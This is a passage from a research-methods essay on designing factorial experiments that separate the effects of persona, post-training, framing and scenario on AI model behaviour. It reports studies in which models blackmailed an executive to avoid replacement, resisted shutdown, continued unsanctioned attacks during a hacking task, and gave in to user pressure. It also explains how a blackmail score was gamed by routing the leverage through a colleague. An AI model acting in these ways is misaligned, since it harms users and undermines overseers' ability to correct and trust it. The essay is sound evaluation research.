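and a replay measures only the second factor. Suppose that a model reaches this point in 2% of runs and then always continues. If telling it at the outset that all outsiders are real halved the first factor, the overall rate would fall from 2% to 1%, while a replay that gave the same information at the later point would show no effect. The finding that facts about the maintainer did not deter Mythos 5 therefore applies to a model already in the middle of an attack.

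The starting point also affects comparisons between models. In AISI's replays, every model continued from a summary of what Mythos 5 had done, including a plan that some of them might never have formed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued that attack, but almost never reached the same stage in the 100 challenges. Replaying each model from its own transcripts would be fairer. Researchers could also include starting points from the 112 runs without unsanctioned actions, to see how close those came to an attack.

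None of the replays changed the persona. The system prompt always gave the model the role of a cybersecurity expert in a hacking competition and included an instruction not to give up if its first approach failed. Either detail could have contributed to the attacks. Researchers could replay the same summaries with the role, the encouragement, both, or neither, but this would test only whether a new role can stop an attack that began under the old one. To learn whether the role helped start the attack, they would have to rerun the task from the beginning in a simulation.

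## How the experiments compare, and a design that combines them

| Case | Varied | Held fixed | Outcome | Interactions tested | Real behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants and candidates | Attributes of each profile | The task | People's choices | Yes, for some attributes | Yes, in Swiss referendums |
| Moral Machine | Nine features of an accident; persona in one study | Type of dilemma | Whom the model spares | Persona by model | No |
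| Simulated consumers | Price, wording, persona | Products on offer | Probability of a choice | Yes, wording by price cue | No, only survey answers |
| Before and after training | Checkpoint, one persona attribute | Questions and examples | Log odds of two answers | Yes, checkpoint by attribute | No, only survey answers |
| Questionnaires and behaviour | Persona, test format, name of the experiment | Model in each comparison | Self-reports, small tasks | Some | No |
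| Workplace agents | 12 features of the situation | The AI's job in each workplace | Unsanctioned actions | Barely | No |
| Hiring | Names, education, context; checkpoint in one study | Rest of the application | Invitations and ratings | Some, often incompletely | Yes for employers, no for models |
| Replayed incident | Facts and instructions in the model's notes | Role and earlier actions | Whether the attack continues | No | The original attack was real, the replays simulated |

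In all eight experiments in the table, researchers made the changes themselves, so they could attribute differences in responses to those changes. The experiments differ most in what they left out. Only two systematically varied the stage of training. The best evidence about real behaviour comes from human voters and employers. The replay of AISI's security incident began with something a model had really done, but it kept the persona constant. None of the eight crossed training, persona, framing and scenario in one experiment.

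### Choosing the levels

A combined design would run every checkpoint with every persona, framing and scenario. Suppose we choose:

- four checkpoints of one open-weight model: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning
- six personas: an empty system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", an employee with a name but no traits, a ruthless trader, a cautious compliance officer and a nurse
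- four framings: the prompt presents the case as a test or as real use, and describes the options as gains or as losses
- thirty scenarios, each in five paraphrases

Half of the personas are default prompts or close to default, because no single default prompt is neutral. Suppose the trader raises the log odds of fraud by 1.2 compared with the empty system prompt, but by only 0.3 compared with the named employee. Most of the 1.2 increase would then come from playing any human employee. A researcher who compared the trader with only the empty prompt would have wrongly attributed that part to the trader's ruthlessness.

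All four checkpoints need the same prompt text, which in practice has to start with a few completed examples, as Zhou and colleagues' did. The post-trained checkpoints should also answer some of the prompts in their usual chat format. The results should include the share of unusable replies for every checkpoint, because a persona or a training stage can change that share too.

### Scenarios and wordings as samples

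We want to know about these particular personas, but each paraphrase or scenario only stands in for others that would have worked as well. The design should therefore treat paraphrases and scenarios as samples from larger sets.

Testing a few wordings is often enough to reveal that an effect depends on the wording. In Mohammadi's test, the word "only" produced a rise with some wordings and a fall with others. Five wordings drawn at random would include at least one of each about 81% of the time.

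Persona descriptions need the same treatment. Suppose a persona's effect varies between equally good descriptions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If we write five descriptions and reuse them in all thirty scenarios, this variation alone leaves a standard error of 10/√5, or 4.5 points, and adding scenarios won't reduce it. If we instead write a new description for each combination of scenario and paraphrase, 150 in all, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

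Good scenarios are harder to write than paraphrases. Järviniemi and colleagues struggled to write workplaces in which all 12 of their factors could vary sensibly, and consider this the main limit on how many different workplaces they could study. Even then, some factors never varied in some workplaces. Using fewer factors makes it easier to write more scenarios.

### Decisions to make before the first call

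The experimenter should fix the target profile distribution in advance, since every average depends on it. Equal weights are not neutral. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that even a uniform distribution depends on which options the researcher listed. With the six personas above, equal weights give half the weight to the three default or nearly default prompts, and adding a seventh persona would change every average.

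Each scenario should let the model take an action that software can record, such as approving a payment, and experimenters should ask the model in a separate call what it would do. Both measurements are needed because Han and colleagues found that a persona can change a model's self-reports without a matching change in its behaviour.

Ten of the thirty scenarios should stay out of the analysis until the statistical model is final. All versions of a scenario must go on the same side of this split, as Zhou and colleagues did with their held-out questions, because a paraphrase of a scenario already used to fit the model is not a new test. We can then fit the model with and without an interaction between checkpoint and persona, and see which predicts the ten held-out scenarios better. The final estimates can then use all thirty.

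### The hierarchical model

Let p be the probability of the behaviour in a given call. A suitable model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + M + P + F + MP + MF + PF + MPF + S + SM + SP + SF + SMP + W + WM

Here μ is the overall average, and M, P and F are the adjustments for the checkpoint, persona and framing used in that call. Letters written together stand for an interaction, so MP is the further adjustment for that persona at that checkpoint. S and W stand for the scenario and the wording.

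The terms that contain S or W come from normal distributions centred on zero, and the model is hierarchical because it estimates the width of each distribution. If a few calls suggest a very large persona effect in one scenario, the model pulls that estimate towards the average of the others. The widths are also useful results because they measure how much effects vary. If a persona adds 1 to the log odds on average and this effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between scenarios, the persona raises the behaviour in about 98% of scenarios. With a standard deviation of 2, the figure falls to about 69%.

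Järviniemi and colleagues say a hierarchical model would be more principled than their pooled analysis, because it would count even a huge sample from one workplace as only one observation of how sensitive an AI model is in general. They pooled the data instead because a hierarchical model would have needed many more than 11 workplaces to give precise answers.

They also checked how well their additive model fitted the data. For a few combinations of model and workplace, they ran the same configurations thirty times each to estimate how much of the behaviour was predictable. Even with workplace-specific details added, the additive model captured on average only about half of what was predictable. Some of the rest could come from interactions or from random scenario details that the additive model left out.

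### Why no single percentage answers the question

Many people want a result such as "60% persona and 40% training". The usual way to get one is a *variance share*. We calculate how much each term varies over the target profile distribution and divide by the total:

share of persona = Var(P) / [Var(M) + Var(P) + Var(F) + Var(MP) + …]

The shares add up neatly only if the factors are independent in that distribution. If traders appear mainly in financial scenarios, some of the variance belongs to both persona and scenario, and dividing it between them requires another rule, such as the Shapley value.

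Here is an invented example with one scenario, one framing, two checkpoints and one persona that is either present or absent. The cells give log odds, with probabilities in brackets:

| Checkpoint | Without the persona | With the persona | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2 (12%) | −1 (27%) | +1 |
| Trained model | −3 (5%) | 0 (50%) | +3 |

Both checkpoints average −1.5, so the main effect of training is zero and so is its variance share. The persona adds 2 on average, which moves the cells 1 above or below the overall mean and gives a variance of 1. The interaction moves each cell by a further 0.5 in one direction or the other, for a variance of 0.25. The shares are therefore

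training 0 / 1.25 = 0%, persona 1 / 1.25 = 80%, interaction 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%

Yet training tripled the persona's effect, from 1 to 3 in log odds (a gain, or multiplier, of 3). It made the behaviour more common with the persona and rarer without it, by equal amounts in log odds, so the two changes cancel in the average. A developer who read "0% training" would miss that post-training had raised the rate under this persona from 27% to 50%.

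The percentages also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. If only 10% of conversations use the persona, the same four cells give 26% for training, 59% for persona and 15% for the interaction. If we analyse probabilities instead of log odds, with equal weights, we get 5%, 76% and 19%. Some analysts add a constant of π²/3 (about 3.29) to the total variance to represent the randomness of individual answers, which lowers the persona's share in log odds from 80% to 22%.

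"Persona" is a misleading label for the 80%, because the jump from −3 to 0 depends on both the persona text and the training. The four cells and the differences between them show what the persona does to each checkpoint and what training does with and without the persona, which no percentage can show.

### What the design costs

The combined design has 4 × 6 × 4 × 30 × 5 = 14,400 prompts, counting each text once for every checkpoint that reads it. Ten calls per prompt bring the total to 144,000, less than a quarter of the number of samples in *Propensity Inference*. If the outcome is a choice between two letters and the model's weights are public, the researcher can read the probabilities directly from one pass per prompt. Actions that take several steps still require repeated runs.

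Cost has already reduced the precision of some studies. For example, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested OpenAI's o1 on only a tenth as many scenarios as some other models to limit costs.

If money is short, it's better to cut repeated calls than scenarios. Suppose that a persona's effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the behaviour occurs about half the time. Ignoring differences between wordings, the standard error of the persona's average effect at one checkpoint would be:

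| Scenarios | Calls per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2.0 points |
| 30 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 15 | 10 | 2.9 points |

The last two rows cost the same.

A fractional design is another way to save money. Take a smaller version with four factors of two levels each: training (T), persona (P), test or real use (E), and gains or losses (G). The full version has 16 cells. If we code the levels as −1 and +1 and run only the eight cells in which the four codes multiply to +1, we halve the cost, but three pairs of interactions become impossible to tell apart:

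- training by persona, and test cue by gain or loss
- training by test cue, and persona by gain or loss
- training by gain or loss, and persona by test cue

We most want to estimate the training-by-persona interaction, so this fraction is a bad choice unless we are confident that the test cue and the gain-or-loss wording don't interact. A better plan is to run these eight cells in a randomly chosen half of the scenarios and the other eight in the rest. The unwanted interaction then adds to the estimate in one half and subtracts from it in the other, so it cancels in the average. We still can't separate the two interactions within a single scenario, which makes it harder to estimate how much the training-by-persona interaction varies between scenarios. The same approach in the larger design, with two of the four framings run in each case, would reduce the 14,400 prompts to 7,200.

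With many factors, researchers usually draw combinations at random. The 12 factors in *Propensity Inference* allow about 7.4 million combinations in a workplace where all of them vary. Random draws don't systematically confound any two interactions, but they leave very few observations of any particular combination.

### A full factorial with 32 cells

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested every combination of five factors. The system prompt told the model either to put accuracy first or to make the user feel satisfied and agreed with. The user's message could include any combination of four kinds of pressure, which gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 cells. The questions came from two multiple-choice knowledge tests, one in English and one in Chinese, with about 30,000 questions in total. The researchers measured deference by having the user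 suggest a wrong answer and recording whether the model gave in.

They fitted a logistic model for each of six models, including an interaction between the system prompt and each kind of pressure. From the published coefficients we can work out how each pressure changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's log odds of giving in:

| Pressure from the user | System prompt puts accuracy first | System prompt puts agreement first |
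|---|---|---|
| Demands obedience | +0.16 | −1.35 |
| Questions the model's competence | +0.16 | −0.35 |
| Makes approval conditional | +0.24 | −1.19 |
| Forbids contradicting the user's version of reality | +1.28 | −0.87 |

The average effect of the last kind of pressure is +0.21 and not statistically significant, but the pressure multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 under one system prompt and more than halved them under the other. An and colleagues interpret the interactions as a sign that the system prompt can dampen the effect of pressure, but here the effect changed direction. Perhaps the combination of an agreeable role and a bullying user made the model suspicious, though the study didn't test this.

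The effects also differed between models. Demanding obedience lowered deference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max when averaged over the two system prompts, but raised it in GPT-5 and three smaller Qwen models.

The study's full factorial design has 32 cells and can estimate all ten two-way interactions, but the fitted model includes only four. It doesn't show, for example, whether an insult matters more when the user also demands obedience. Each pressure had only one wording, so the confidence intervals account for variation between questions but not between wordings. Adding a pressure also made the prompt longer, and the study had no neutral text of the same length for comparison. The coefficient tables omit the intercepts, so readers can't convert the effects into rates.

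### Many tests and one plan

Those two tables of results contain 108 coefficients. If none of the factors had any effect, about five would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The combined design has the same problem, because its 96 combinations of checkpoint, persona and framing allow 95 independent comparisons, and searching through them all will turn up some significant results by chance.

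A pre-registered plan should name one main comparison, such as the difference in the trader persona's effect between the base model and the final checkpoint, in log odds. It should also fix the scale, the weights, the number of calls, the treatment of refusals and the correction for the remaining tests. Shrinkage in the hierarchical model moderates extreme estimates for individual scenarios, but it doesn't stop a researcher from choosing the most interesting comparison after seeing the results.

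A plan can still be useful after it changes, provided the researchers report the changes. Järviniemi and colleagues list three departures from their plan. They dropped three models that proved too expensive, and made two changes to the statistical analysis that barely affected the results. They also realised late in the project that they should have adjusted for the number of parameters in each group of factors, but decided not to rerun everything.

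Part of a study can also serve as a test of the rest. Zhou and colleagues finalized a new questionnaire-style prompt before collecting data with it, then tested whether gains learned for that prompt still predicted better than gains carried over from older prompts. The newly learned gains predicted better in OLMo-3 and Tülu 3. Later runs gave the same result for three more models and were inconclusive for Qwen3.5.

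### Closed models without a base checkpoint

Outside researchers can't run this design on Claude, GPT or Gemini models because the companies don't publish the base versions. Without those, researchers can't estimate the checkpoint terms or attribute any of the results to post-training. They can still measure how persona, framing and scenario interact in the finished model.

An older release is a poor substitute for a base model, since it may also differ in size and pretraining data. An open-weight model is no better, because gains estimated on one model usually predicted another's persona effects worse than a single multiplier did. For models without a base version, Zhou and colleagues offer a narrower test that uses persona effects under one prompt to predict those under another. After the prompt was reworded, refitting this relationship predicted persona effects better than reusing the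 old fit in all six models they tried. The test measures how stable a persona effect is, but not where it came from.

Developers can run the full design themselves, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model in the coin-flip test. They could publish the cell probabilities without releasing the weights.

### AI agents that run the experiments

Much of this work is repetitive, and AI agents can already do some of it. Thomson built Prism, a tool that uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to test the effects of controlled changes to an evaluation. One agent chooses a hypothesis and writes it down. Another finds the exact text to edit, and a third runs each version of the evaluation and reports only whether the runs worked. A fourth compares the transcripts without being told the hypothesis or which condition each transcript came from.

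In a test without human help, Prism studied the scenario in which an email agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It examined three parts of the prompt that normally stay constant: encouragement to work independently, an instruction to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals, and a claim that nobody would read its private reasoning. Prism sometimes replaced a sentence with a neutral one of about the same length, to check that any effect came from the sentence's content and not just from changing the prompt.

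The most useful result concerned the scenario's own scoring. For GPT-4.1, two changes gave these results:

| Change to the prompt | Scenario's own blackmail score | Any use of the affair as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the encouragement, the instruction and a line telling the model not to wait for confirmation | 78% → 26% | 96% → 90% |
| Say that people will review the reasoning | 85% → 60% | 94% → 86% |

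The built-in score counted a reply as blackmail only if the model emailed the executive and used the word "blackmail" or "leverage". After the changes, GPT-4.1 more often instead gave the information to a sympathetic colleague who could apply the pressure. A researcher relying on this score would have concluded that a small edit to the prompt prevented most of the blackmail.

Prism also corrected one of its own findings. Removing the instruction about goals seemed to cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate of resistance to shutdown from 88% to 55%, but the language model that classified the replies agreed only moderately with a second judge. With a more reliable classifier and a larger sample, the rates were 78% and 75%. The whole investigation took nine rounds and cost about $110 in API fees, plus use of a Claude subscription.

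Prism's final report is too confident in claiming that none of the three features affected whether the models misbehaved. With 80 runs per condition, the fall in the misbehavior rate from 94% to 86% has a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +2 points. In log odds, the estimated effect is −0.87, which would be large if it were real. The report does acknowledge that it could have missed small reductions in the rate.

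The blinding was also incomplete, because the agent that analysed the transcripts could see the length of each condition's prompt. Prism corrected for multiple tests within each round but not across rounds. Nine independent rounds, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 37% chance of producing at least one.

The investigation was not a factorial experiment either. It used one scenario, and its largest effect came from removing three pieces of text at once, so it can't show which mattered or whether they interacted. Prism seems best suited to the early stages of the combined design, where it could look for faulty scoring, suggest control sentences and find scenarios with rates well away from 0% and 100%. The researchers could then finalize the plan and let the agents run it, keeping the ten held-back scenarios where the agents can't read them.
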